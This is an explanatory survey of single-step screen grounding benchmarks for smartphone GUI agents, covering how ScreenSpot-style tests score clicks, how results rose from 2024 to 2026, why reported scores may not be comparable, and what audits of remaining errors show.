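# Evaluating smartphone GUI agents on single-step screen grounding: what ScreenSpot-style tests measure and what they leave out

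## How a single-step grounding test works

A smartphone GUI agent is a computer system that operates a phone through its graphical user interface (GUI), the buttons, icons and text fields that a person uses. It takes in the screen as an image and acts by tapping, typing and swiping. It is usually built around a vision-language model, a neural network that accepts pictures and text and produces text. Systems that tap through apps for their owners are already available on ordinary phones. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini assistant opens an app on a virtual screen, taps through it and stops just before checkout so that the user can confirm. Google began in March 2026 with six apps for rides and food. By November its list had 134 apps, though some did not yet work with the feature.

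A single-step grounding test is a standard way to test one part of a smartphone GUI agent by itself. "Grounding" means finding the place on a screen that an instruction refers to. The model receives one screenshot and one instruction, such as "open notifications", and gives the point to tap. A scoring program checks whether that point lies on the right element, without carrying out the tap. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot, from which a family of later tests descends. It is less obvious how much a good score reveals about an agent's ability to finish a whole task on a phone. That depends on what grounding contributes to the agent's work.

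### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Ning, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine to Act*, write it down compactly. At step t the agent has the user's instruction g and a screenshot sₜ. It performs an action aₜ, and the phone then shows a new screenshot:

sₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)

The formula treats the new screen as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the old screen and the action, so the same tap can lead to different screens, as when an advert pops up. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of screenshots and actions from the first screen to the last.

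Suppose the user wants to know whether a parcel has shipped, and the phone shows the home screen of a shopping app. The agent looks at a screenshot and decides to open the app's notifications. It finds the bell icon near the top right corner and taps it. A list of messages appears, and the cycle repeats with a screenshot of the list.

A prompt for an Android agent in *GUI-CC* (2026) illustrates one turn of the loop. The model, GPT-5.5, receives the task, the history of its past actions and the current screenshot, and must reply with a single next action. The ten action types include tapping, scrolling, typing, going back, waiting and declaring the task finished. A tap, long press or scroll also needs a position, given in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The prompt also instructs the model not to repeat an action that has already failed to change the screen. SeeClick, the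 agent Cheng and colleagues built alongside their test, takes similar inputs, including its previous four actions, and can also end an episode by declaring the task impossible.

### Deciding what to do and finding where to tap

After seeing the screen, the agent has to decide what to do next (open the notifications) and locate the place to touch (the bell icon). The model, or the part of a model, that makes the decision is called the planner, and locating the place to touch is called grounding.

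In *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the two jobs between two models. A general-purpose model reads the screenshot and writes a short plan, including a description of the element to touch. A second model, UGround, which they trained only to locate things, takes the description and the screenshot and returns coordinates. Other agents use one model for everything. With the Android prompt in *GUI-CC*, for example, the model gives the action type, a few words describing the target, and the pixel position in one reply.

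Distinguishing planning from grounding helps diagnose failures even when a single model does both. Gou and colleagues sampled 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the planner, and sorted them by hand into planning errors, where the planner described the wrong element, and grounding errors, where the description was right but the coordinates were wrong. Planning errors were the main cause in every part, usually because the planner had clearly described an element the agent should not have touched. On the phone and desktop parts of ScreenSpot, though, a considerable share of the failures were grounding errors. Many of these involved icons whose meaning nobody could guess from the picture, such as the stylised dollar sign that stands for the payment app Zelle. Models have improved so much since GPT-4o that the proportions are out of date, but failures can still be sorted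 this way.

An agent does not always have to find the tap point itself. Android keeps a description of each screen called the view hierarchy, a tree in which every element has a class name, a bounding box and sometimes a text label. If the agent can read this tree, it only has to name an element, and ordinary software looks up the position. In *UIBert*, Bai, Zang and colleagues (2021) explain the tree's structure and point out that developers can leave most of the fields empty and that quite different trees can produce the same visible screen.

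The tree is often wrong or missing. Li and Li (2022), in *Spotlight*, cite earlier findings that 37.4% of screens had hierarchies containing objects with invalid boxes, and that 92.0% of floating action buttons (the round button that hovers over many Android screens) had no text label. Cheng and colleagues add that such structured text is hard to obtain on iOS and omits layout and images. Gou and colleagues note that fetching the tree delays the agent at every step.

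An agent that relies on screenshots alone avoids these problems, but it also loses the list of elements. It has to turn "the bell" into a pair of coordinates from pixels alone, and one wrong pair can leave it stuck on the wrong screen for the rest of the task. On recorded web tasks, where the comparison was possible, SeeClick trailed the best methods that read the page's HTML. Cheng and colleagues attributed the gap to the fact that predicting coordinates is harder than choosing from a list.

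### The test item and its score

A grounding test removes the planner and keeps the locating. Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WinDOM*, whose own data come from a browser copy of Windows 11, define a test item in a way that applies equally to phones. An item is a triple

(s, q, B)

in which s is a screenshot, q is an instruction in everyday language, and B = [x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂] is the target box, the rectangle around the element that the instruction refers to. The first two numbers give its top left corner and the last two its bottom right corner. The model receives s and q but never B. It produces text, and a fixed piece of software, the parser, extracts a point p = (x, y) from that text.

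Box scoring then amounts to four comparisons:

hit(p, B) = 1 if x₁ ≤ x ≤ x₂ and y₁ ≤ y ≤ y₂, and 0 otherwise.

If the parser finds no point in the model's text, Li Chen and colleagues count the item as a miss and do not record it as a separate kind of failure. Over a test of N items, click accuracy is the average:

click accuracy = (1/N) × [hit(p₁, B₁) + hit(p₂, B₂) + … + hit(p_N, B_N)]

Cheng and colleagues defined the measure as the proportion of items for which the predicted location falls inside the target box. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of how to train GUI agents, applies the same rule to two of ScreenSpot's successors.

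A test item might pair a phone screenshot 1080 pixels wide and 2400 high with the instruction "open notifications". The target is a bell icon with the box [930, 110, 1030, 210]. One model answers (985, 161), which is a hit because 985 lies between 930 and 1030 and 161 lies between 110 and 210. Another model answers (912, 67) and misses by 18 pixels to the left and 43 pixels above the box. Those coordinates would give the first model's point if read as thousandths of the screen's width and height, but a scorer that expects pixels can't detect the difference in units. The box covers 10,000 of the screen's 2,592,000 pixels, or about 0.4%, so a random tap would almost never hit it.

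Some models answer with a rectangle instead of a point. The common rule is to take the centre of the predicted rectangle [a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂] as the tap:

p = ((a₁ + a₂)/2, (b₁ + b₂)/2)

Zhang, Xie and colleagues used this rule in *Reinforced UI Instruction Grounding* (2023), before ScreenSpot existed, and Cheng and colleagues applied it to the models they compared. Because only the rectangle's centre counts, the results can be slightly odd. For the bell, the loose rectangle [900, 90, 1060, 240] scores a hit because its centre is at (980, 165). The rectangle [760, 110, 1030, 210] contains the whole icon but scores nothing, because its centre is at (895, 160). The rule makes sense if the aim is to predict a tap, since a finger lands on one spot and the quality of the outline doesn't affect the result.

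Box scoring counts a tap in the centre of the bell the same as one just inside its edge, and a miss by a few pixels the same as a miss by half a screen. Cheng and colleagues measured how far SeeClick's wrong answers fell from their targets and found that most were close. This suggests that the model had often recognised the right element but aimed badly, which click accuracy alone cannot show.

The rule also accepts only one answer, the box that comes with the item, even if other elements would satisfy the instruction. Li Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not assume the instruction picks out a single element. If the shopping app also had a menu entry labelled "Notifications", a tap on it would count as a miss.

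The format still requires some interpretation. Gou and colleagues distinguish instructions that describe how an element looks ("red icon"), where it is ("button at the top left corner") and what it does ("navigate back to the homepage"). ScreenSpot's annotators mostly wrote the last kind, so a model has to know that "close" refers to the X in the corner of a window. Gou and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a planner, GPT-4o, which looked at each ScreenSpot item and wrote its own description of the target for UGround to locate. Average click accuracy rose from 73.3% to 81.4%, but with a stronger 7-billion-parameter version of UGround it fell from 86.3% to 84.0%. A plausible explanation is that the planner did some of the interpreting for the weaker model, and that the stronger one needed less of that help and lost more accuracy from the planner's mistakes.

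### Where the task came from

Models matched instructions to places on a phone screen before ScreenSpot, but for several years they chose from a list of objects. In *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, Li, He and colleagues (2020) wanted a system that could follow written help pages on an Android phone. They used one model to extract the phrases that describe each action and another to match each phrase to an object on the screen. To train the second model, they drew on Rico, a public collection of Android screens from 2017. Annotators discarded screens whose view hierarchy did not match the picture, and the researchers then used templates to generate 295,476 single-step commands for the remaining 25,677 screens, with targets such as "the icon to the right of Send". The model scored every object in the view hierarchy and chose the one with the highest score,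 so it could not select anything the hierarchy left out.

*ActionBert* (2020) used a similar task, in which the model saw a screenshot and a description and had to pick the matching component from a list of about 20. A random guess would therefore be right about one time in twenty. Bai and colleagues released another dataset for this task, again from Rico. Li and Li no longer gave the model the view hierarchy as a description of the screen, but they still needed the position of every element, because their model classified each element as yes or no and chose the one with the highest probability of yes.

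Zhang and colleagues dropped the list. Their model received a screenshot and an instruction and wrote out the coordinates of a box. It located 81.2% of targets in apps it had seen in training and 73.9% in apps it had not. This is the modern task except for the test material. A few months later, in January 2024, Cheng and colleagues objected that grounding research had mostly been limited to Android screens from 2017. For ScreenSpot, four annotators took new screenshots during their everyday use of phones and computers, drew boxes around elements they often used, and wrote an instruction for each. The resulting test has about 1,200 items across phone, desktop and web.

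### What holding everything else fixed buys

A single-step grounding test requires no phone, app installation, account login or emulator resets between attempts, so a laboratory can run it on every version of a model during training. Tests with live apps are expensive enough that Gou and colleagues ran them only with their own grounding model.

The screenshots also stay the same, so even if a shopping app redesigns its home page, two laboratories can give two models the same test a year apart. No human or second model judges the answers. Li Chen and colleagues also use the point-in-box check to filter out bad training examples, because they consider a fixed geometric rule easy to audit and reproduce.

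Single-step grounding tests are most useful for tracing failures. When an agent fails at a full task, such as checking on a parcel, the planner may have chosen the wrong menu, the page may have loaded late, or the tap may have landed beside the bell icon. Failure on a grounding item has fewer possible causes. If the instruction is clear, the target box is correct and the parser has read the answer properly, a miss means that the model could not locate the element. Those conditions do not always hold, but each can be checked separately.

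Other kinds of study can measure what a single-screenshot test cannot. Audits re-examine the errors. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, for example, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) executed clicks that box scoring had rejected to see whether they had the same effect as clicking the target. Controlled experiments change the prompt, output format, instruction or screen and keep the rest constant. In recorded-task tests such as AndroidControl, the agent must give the next action at each step of a stored human demonstration. In live tests such as AndroidWorld, the agent operates an emulated phone, and the test checks the device's final state.

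## What the benchmarks contain and how scores have risen

ScreenSpot has 1,272 instructions for just over 600 screenshots. Of these instructions, 502 are for phone screens (iOS and Android), 334 for desktop computers and 436 for web pages. Researchers still routinely report scores on ScreenSpot or its corrected version, ScreenSpot-v2, and most published figures for phones come from these two tests.

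### How the annotators built ScreenSpot

Cheng and colleagues recruited four master's and doctoral students in computer science as annotators, each working on particular platforms. For phones and desktops, the annotators chose commonly used apps and operations. For the web, they chose development, shopping, forum and tool sites from WebArena, an existing test environment for web agents. All the screens and instructions are in English, so the test leaves out Arabic screens, for example, where the layout runs from right to left. The phone items therefore cover what a few technically minded people often do on English-language phones.

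The test instructions are short commands. Cheng and colleagues give a similar phone example when they explain how they trained SeeClick. The command is "View the new album of Jony J", and the answer is "click (0.49, 0.40)", a point near the middle of the screen. Two invented examples in the same style are "play the next song" and "turn on dark mode".

Each target is either text or an icon/widget. A menu entry that reads "Notifications" is a text target, and a bell with no label is an icon. A model can often find a text target by matching words in the instruction to words on the screen. For an icon, it has to interpret the picture, and Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tried had difficulty with icons.

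ScreenSpot's targets are fairly large, covering 2.01% of the screenshot on average according to Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, so a random tap would succeed about once in 50 tries. They also object that the screenshots are crops of a larger screen, which leaves the model less to search.

### The corrections in ScreenSpot-v2

*OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes some of the errors that models made on ScreenSpot to flaws in the test. Some instructions contained spelling mistakes or named elements that were not on the screen. Others had several valid answers, but the test accepted only one. Some items were near-duplicates, and some target boxes were in the wrong place.

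They replaced the problematic items with new ones, redrew the incorrect boxes, and rewrote instructions that simply named an element, such as "click the Open button", as more natural requests. The total number of items stayed the same. They changed 144 items, or 11.3% of the test: 53 of the 502 phone items (10.6%), 28 of the 334 desktop items (8.4%) and 63 of the 436 web items (14.4%).

These changes alone raise a model's score by three or four points. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*, Shi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on both versions. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open general-purpose vision-language model, rose from 89.8% to 93.7%. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rose from 84.7% to 88.0%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised for GUIs, rose from 85.5% to 88.8%. The largest changes on phones were in the two Qwen models' icon scores, which each rose by nearly eight points. Part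 of the rise presumably comes from removing faults that no model could have overcome. The replacement items may also be easier than the originals, and we can't separate the two effects using these scores. Either way, comparing a 2024 score on ScreenSpot with a 2026 score on ScreenSpot-v2 requires a correction.

### Harder tests, mostly without phones

ScreenSpot-Pro has small targets on large screens. Li and colleagues asked people with at least five years' experience with a program to record items during their normal work. A keyboard shortcut captured the screen and let them draw a box around the target and write the instruction while they still remembered what they were doing. At least two annotators then reviewed each item and fixed ambiguous instructions so that each matched only one target. The benchmark has 1,581 items, each with its own screenshot, from professional software such as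 AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB and from the ordinary functions of Windows, macOS and Linux.

The average ScreenSpot-Pro target covers 0.07% of the screen, equivalent to a square about 76 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 monitor. Target size matters because the service that runs the model first shrinks any image above its size limit, and the model then processes the result in square patches, typically 28 to 56 pixels wide. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on ScreenSpot-Pro targets of different sizes. Direct clicks succeeded 7% of the time when the shrunken target was less than half a patch wide, and about 60% of the time when it was at least one patch wide.

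Phone screenshots can be shrunk in the same way. A 1080 by 2400 screenshot has 2.6 million pixels, but Gemma-4-31B, one of the models in the *GUI-Lens* experiments, received images of only about 0.65 million pixels. At that limit, the bell icon from the earlier example would shrink from 100 pixels wide to 50.

OSWorld-G also uses desktop screens, at ordinary resolution, and sorts its items by the skill they require: reading text, recognising elements, understanding layout, or fine manipulation such as grabbing a slider handle. Some targets are marked with a polygon instead of a box, and a few items have no target. UI-Vision, another desktop test, has 1,772 basic instructions, 1,772 functional ones that describe what an element does, and 1,935 spatial ones that describe where an element is relative to others.

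The second level of MMBench-GUI is the successor to ScreenSpot that matters most for phones. It reports separate scores for Windows, macOS, Linux, the web, iOS and Android. Each platform has basic instructions and advanced ones, which identify the target less directly, for instance by its function.

| Test | What it adds | Phone screens |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot | everyday apps on several platforms | yes, 502 items |
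| ScreenSpot-v2 | corrected labels and instructions | yes |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | professional software, tiny targets | no |
| OSWorld-G | fine manipulation, layout | no |
| UI-Vision | functional and spatial instructions | no |
| MMBench-GUI level 2 | two levels of instruction on six platforms | yes, iOS and Android |

### How the scores rose

At the start of 2024, general-purpose models could barely do the task. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's vision model, hit 16.2% of ScreenSpot's targets, and two open general-purpose models hit between 5% and 6%. Models trained on screens did better. CogAgent, with 18 billion parameters, reached 47.4%, and SeeClick, about half that size, reached 53.4%.

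SeeClick's lead was widest on phone icons, where it scored 52.0% against CogAgent's 24.0%. Its training data may explain this. Cheng and colleagues took about 40,000 phone widgets with written descriptions, such as "play music" for a play button, and used each description as the instruction and the widget as the answer.

Wu and colleagues scaled this kind of training up to 13 million elements on 2.2 million screenshots. Their model, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, reached 84.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 in 2024. UI-Venus-72B, a much larger GUI model from 2025, reached 95.3%. By then general-purpose models performed nearly as well as GUI-specific models. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, scored 93.7%.

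In late 2026, the strongest open models that Yuan and colleagues evaluated scored 93 to 96%. Newer small models score in the same range. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports 93.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and *Seg2Click* (2026) reports 94.1% for one with 9 billion. *GroundAnything* (2026) introduces a model that scores 95.6%, and the paper ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above it.

The table below shows the phone scores over this period. The first two rows come from Cheng and colleagues, the next two from Wu and colleagues, the Qwen figures from Shi and colleagues, and the UI-Venus and GPT-5.5 figures from Fu and colleagues.

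| Model | Test | Phone text | Phone icons | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | ScreenSpot | 22.6% | 24.5% | 16.2% |
| SeeClick | ScreenSpot | 78.0% | 52.0% | 53.4% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 95.2% | 75.8% | 84.1% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B with GPT-4o as planner | ScreenSpot-v2 | 96.2% | 83.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 98.6% | 84.8% | 88.0% |
| UI-Venus-72B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 99.7% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
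| Qwen3-VL-8B | ScreenSpot-v2 | 99.3% | 88.6% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with up to four extra views | ScreenSpot-v2 | 98.3% | 89.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping | ScreenSpot-v2 | 98.3% | 94.8% | 96.8% |

Models were close to solving text targets on phones by the end of 2024, and since then nearly all the progress on phones has been on icons. Few errors remain, which is hard to see from percentages alone. Wu and colleagues report scores to two decimals, and these are consistent with a phone section of about 290 text targets and 211 icons. On those counts, Qwen3-VL-8B missed two text targets and 24 icons. GPT-5.5 with cropping missed five text targets and 11 icons, and its one-point lead over UI-Venus-72B on icons amounts to two icons.

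Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen in the same way but faster, coming close to the test's ceiling in less than two years even though its makers designed it to be out of reach. When the test appeared in January 2025, the best model scored 18.9%, and GPT-4o, answering directly, scored 0.8%. GPT-5.5 reached 74.8% in a single pass in 2026. In September 2026, *GroundAnything* reported a score of 93.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

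### Why two scores may not be comparable

Some entries come from a single model call, and others from a system that calls the model several times. *GUI-Lens*, for example, uses one program to read the text on the screen and another to detect buttons and icons, then gives the model their positions along with the screenshot. The model picks a region to enlarge, looks again, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. A separate call to the same model checks each proposed region or click and can send the search back to the full screen.

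The system has to convert the final answer back to the original screen. If the crop covers [x₀, x₁] by [y₀, y₁] and the model sees it at width W and height H, a click at (u, v) in the crop corresponds to

x = x₀ + u × (x₁ − x₀)/W

y = y₀ + v × (y₁ − y₀)/H

Suppose the target is the bell icon with the box [930, 110, 1030, 210]. The model chooses the top right quarter of the 1080 by 2400 screen, from 540 to 1080 across and from 0 to 1200 down, and receives it enlarged to 1080 by 2400. A click at (890, 320) in the enlarged crop becomes (985, 160) on the phone, which is a hit. The enlargement also halves any error, so a click 40 pixels off in the crop is 20 pixels off on the phone.

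On ScreenSpot-Pro, the gain from zooming can be much larger than the differences between models. OS-Atlas-7B scores 18.9% by itself. *MHVF* (2026) lists scores from 31.0% to 49.7% for the same model with different zooming schemes, one of which also used GPT-4o to decide where to look. With the *GUI-Lens* procedure, Gemma-4-31B rose from 7.5% to 69.5% and GPT-5.5 from 74.8% to 87.9%.

Giving a model extra views of a screenshot helps much less on ScreenSpot-v2, because its targets are larger than those in ScreenSpot-Pro. When Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B up to four additional views of each screenshot, its score rose by 13.9 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.6 on ScreenSpot-v2, where its phone text score fell by a point. The newest models may not need this help. On a sample of 100 ScreenSpot-Pro items, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1-Sol solved 96 directly and 95 with their system.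 The model's service accepted every screenshot at full resolution, so there was little lost detail for cropping to restore.

A multi-pass score is a fair measure of a system if readers know how it was produced. The extra time can be modest. Fu and colleagues gained about 10 points on a 300-item sample of ScreenSpot-Pro with 27% more time, using GPT-5.5 with at most two crops and no checking. But an agent that taps 30 times in a task adds that delay 30 times, and a multi-pass score can't be compared with a single-pass score as if only the model had changed. The same is true of scores from systems that use a planner. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a more detailed instruction first, SeeClick's score on ScreenSpot-v2 rose from 55.1% to 63.6%.

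Test-time adaptation raises a different problem. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) trains the model on each benchmark's own screenshots and instructions before scoring it on that benchmark. The training does not use the target boxes, so the model never receives the answers, but it does practise on the exact questions, which a model tested in the usual way does not. The resulting score estimates how well a model does on screens it has had time to adapt to. That could be relevant to an agent that works in the same few apps every day, but it is a weaker guide to performance in an app the agent has never opened.

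Test items can also enter training data by accident. Wu and colleagues removed ScreenSpot entries from Wave-UI, a public dataset they used for training, to avoid contaminating their evaluation. Anyone who trained on Wave-UI without removing those entries would have trained on part of the test.

Papers also calculate average scores differently. SeeClick's 53.4% is the plain mean of its six category scores, which gives each desktop icon more weight than each phone text target because there are fewer desktop icons. *BiGrounder* counts every item equally, which would raise SeeClick's original score by about two points.

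Published scores for the same model differ between papers. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 49.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro in Fu and colleagues' comparison, 54.8% in Shi and colleagues' and 56.9% in *GroundAnything*. On ScreenSpot-v2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 86.5% in Fu and colleagues' comparison and 88.0% in Shi and colleagues'. Differences in prompts, coordinate conventions and image size can all produce such gaps.

### What a score near the ceiling supports

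New models no longer beat old ones by ten points, so a gap of 1.5 points between two runs of one model matters. Yuan and colleagues collected 58 comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2 from 28 recent papers, each between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size. The median gap was 1.15 points.

To test whether such a gap is meaningful, the study resampled the test items 10,000 times and recomputed the differences between three strong models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The uncertainty on a difference was about 1.4 points in either direction. When the study trained a smaller model three times with the same recipe but different random seeds, the model's score on ScreenSpot-v2 varied by up to 2.6 points. None of the papers surveyed reported this kind of variation. New models led in 38 of the 58 comparisons, but in 21 of those the lead was no larger than the effect of changing the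 seed. Faults in the scoring rule, which the audits of remaining errors examine, add uncertainty of similar size.

Larger differences are still informative. UI-Venus-1.5-8B led the other two strong models by about three points, well outside the uncertainty. Models also scored a median of 4.0 points higher than their own untrained starting points, so the training methods work.

Scores for phones alone are less precise because the sample is smaller. A score of 94.8% on 211 icons has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%, so a difference of a point or two is too small to justify choosing one phone agent over another.

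A score of 95% suggests that the model can usually find a commonly used element on an ordinary English-language screen, given a short and clear command. That was not true of any model in early 2024. If an agent built on the model gets stuck on such a screen, a gross failure to locate elements is unlikely to be the reason.

High accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 carries over only partly to other benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 93.7% on ScreenSpot-v2, but in Shi and colleagues' single-view runs it scores 68.9% on OSWorld-G and 27.3% on UI-Vision, and only 14.3% on UI-Vision's spatial instructions. OSWorld-G and UI-Vision use desktop screens, and small targets account for some of the drop. But scores on phone screens also drop when the instructions get harder. On the Android part of MMBench-GUI level 2, the 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS falls from 93.0% on basic instructions to 80.0% on advanced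 ones, while GPT-5.5 with repeated cropping falls only from 97.5% to 94.4%.

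## What audits of the remaining errors find

A model that scores 95% on the 502 phone items of ScreenSpot-v2 misses about 25 of them, all of which count equally against its click accuracy. Some may be taps on the wrong icon, but others may have landed somewhere that would have worked just as well, or been judged against a target box that is still wrong after ScreenSpot-v2's corrections. Researchers can tell these cases apart by reviewing the rejected clicks one at a time. When models score about a point apart, even a few misjudged clicks could change their order.

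### Clicks that miss the box but work

A web shop often links both the photo and the name of a product to the same page. If the target box surrounds the name, box scoring rejects a click on the photo, although the customer would end up in the same place. Yuan and colleagues therefore define a correct click by its effect. Write o(s, p) for what happens when someone clicks point p on a screen in state s, and o_B for the outcome of clicking the target with box B. A click is outcome-correct if

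o(s, p) = o_B

Clicking different points in one box can have different effects, so o_B is the most common effect in the box, ignoring points where a click does nothing. If there is a tie, o_B is the effect at the centre of the box. This definition can give a different result from box scoring, because a click outside the box may be correct and a click inside it that does nothing may be wrong.

To apply the definition, Yuan and colleagues wrote a program, the probe, that clicks in a real browser. It hovers over a point, records the page, clicks, waits for network traffic to settle and records the page again. It then assigns the click the first outcome that fits: the browser starts to load another page, a new window opens, the page sends a request that would change data on the server, a dialog appears, the visible page changes, or nothing happens. The probe blocks page loads and server requests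 before they take effect, so every click starts from the same state. Two page loads count as the same outcome only if they lead to the same address.

They ran the probe on their own copies of Gitea, a web application where programmers store and discuss code, and an online shop built with Django Oscar. They mapped what each part of a page does, using about 1,000 clicks per page on Gitea and 700 in the shop. Box scoring was wrong about some part of the screen for 17.7% of Gitea's 4,970 working targets and 31.2% of the shop's 1,224. Most of these targets had a duplicate elsewhere on the page, usually a second link to the same address. Text labels were another common case, since a click on the label often puts the cursor in the field beside it. Dead patches mattered less, as only 2.6% of Gitea's targets had a box in which a tenth or more of the area did nothing.

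The probe then carried out the clicks that three strong models had predicted.

| Model | Gitea, box scoring | Gitea, by outcome | Shop, box scoring | Shop, by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3% | 84.3% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1% | 83.2% | 90.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7% | 81.9% | 90.3% | 92.3% |

About one in five of the clicks that box scoring rejected on Gitea had the intended effect, as did about one in three in the shop. Scoring clicks by their effect instead reverses the order of GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B in the shop, though the gap between them is tiny under either rule.

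Duplicated wording explains only part of why rejected clicks worked. The original instructions followed a template, such as 'Click the link "1.25.0"', which fits every link with that text equally well. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each instruction as something a user might ask for, such as going to the admin configuration page. This made the test harder, and box accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points, but 14.3% of rejected clicks on Gitea and 34.8% in the shop still worked.

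### Why the problem is small on phones

Nobody can execute a click on a stored screenshot, so for ScreenSpot-v2 Yuan and colleagues had people judge the errors. They collected the rejected clicks of 11 models: the three above, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and seven versions of it they had trained themselves. They merged clicks that fell close together on the same item, which left 1,036 cases, and drew 360 of these at random. The judges saw the screenshot, a close-up, the instruction, the box and the click, but not the model's name. Two independent reviewers also judged 60 of the cases. They agreed with each other on 98% and with the original labels on at least 95%.

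| Screens | Cases | Outcome-correct | Wrong | Undecided | Outcome-correct share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 20 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% (9.5 to 21.2%) |
| Phone | 104 | 1 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% (0.2 to 5.6%) |
| Desktop | 111 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% (0.2 to 5.2%) |
| All | 360 | 22 | 321 | 17 | 6.4% (4.3 to 9.5%) |

The shares in the last column leave out the undecided cases.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two kinds of interface work. Web pages routinely offer one action through several elements, whereas a native phone or desktop widget usually has a single hit target, the area that responds to a tap. If a shopping app has one bell icon for notifications, tapping anything else will do something different or nothing. Box scoring is therefore nearly sound on phones in this respect. The exception is presumably an app that displays web pages inside itself,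 since those pages can also have duplicate links.

The phone sample is small, though, with six undecided cases and one that was clearly outcome-correct. Such doubts can arise in a list of settings, where the box covers only the words "Dark mode" and the model taps the empty space further along the row. The tap may well work, but there is no way to confirm that from the picture alone. If all six undecided taps would have worked, the phone share would rise to 7 in 104, or 6.7%. Even then, a model with 25 phone misses would gain fewer than two items, about 0.3 percentage points.

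The mix of models is another reason for caution about the 1% phone figure. Across all platforms, 20.6% of rejected clicks were outcome-correct in cases involving one of the three strong models, compared with 2.9% in cases involving only 3-billion-parameter models. Strong models make fewer mistakes, so most of the 104 phone cases probably came from weaker ones. The phone share could be higher for the best models, but this sample is too small to tell.

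An audit of rejected clicks also can't find wrong clicks that were counted as correct because they fell inside the box. On the two web applications, where the probe could check for them, such clicks were about as rare as failures of a click in the exact centre of the box, so they hardly affected the scores. Nobody has run the same check on the phone items.

The judges also found five items whose annotation is probably wrong. In one, the instruction is to switch a temperature display to Fahrenheit, but the box is on "Notifications". Yuan and colleagues still counted clicks on these items as wrong, so their estimate is probably too low.

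Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VenusBench-GD*, looked for such faults by inspecting test items instead of clicks. They found faults in 10.8% of the ScreenSpot-v2 items they checked and in 24.6% of those from CAGUI, a Chinese test for Android. They reported 2.6% for their own benchmark, which the paper introduced, so they had an interest in finding faults elsewhere. Most of the faults in ScreenSpot-v2 were boxes that were too loose or too tight by more than about 40% of the element's area. Such a box often doesn't change whether a click is marked correct, because a click near the middle of the element still falls inside it. That would explain how a model can score 96% when about a tenth of the items are faulty.

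In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of misjudged clicks differently. They sampled 500 misses that landed on another element and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, which element the instruction described. Gemini chose only the annotated target in 94% of cases. So at most 6% of the clicks landed on a valid alternative, and that 6% also includes cases where the annotation was wrong or the instruction fitted neither element.

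This is close to the 6.4% that Yuan and colleagues found, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The *ConClick* sample excludes clicks on the background and comes from five datasets, none of them ScreenSpot-v2. *ConClick* also gives no separate figure for phones, so an average of 6% could again combine a high share on the web with a very low share elsewhere.

### How much a one-point lead is worth

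Clicks that are scored wrongly make two models harder to compare, as do random variation between training seeds and the choice of test items. In Yuan and colleagues' figures for ScreenSpot-v2, all three effects can be as large as a typical reported gap between models.

| Quantity | Size in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Change in score after retraining with another random seed | up to 2.6 |
| Sampling uncertainty when comparing two models | about 1.3 to 1.5 either way |
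| Correct clicks scored as misses | 0.2 to 1.8, depending on the model |
| Median reported gap between a new model and its strongest rival | 1.15 |

Yuan and colleagues found that the random seed could change which of two training methods scored higher. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with each method. The first rewarded only clicks inside the target box, and the second also rewarded clicks on elements with the same effect. With the first seed, the second method scored significantly higher on ScreenSpot-v2, by 1.42 points (p = 0.03). With the third seed, it scored significantly lower (p = 0.02). Averaged over three seeds, the methods differed by less than a tenth of a point. A team that trained only once with each method could have reported a significant result in either direction.

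Whole-task tests of agents have a similar problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs of each agent if the scores vary as much as they typically did in its experiments.

Sampling uncertainty arises because a test contains only some of the screens and instructions that a model might meet. For a single model with a score of 95% on 502 phone items, the usual formula gives

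1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 502) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points either way. The model's accuracy on similar phone items could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 97%.

When two models take the same test, the only items that separate them are those that exactly one of them gets right. If these make up a share d of N items, and the two scores are close, the uncertainty on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(d / N)

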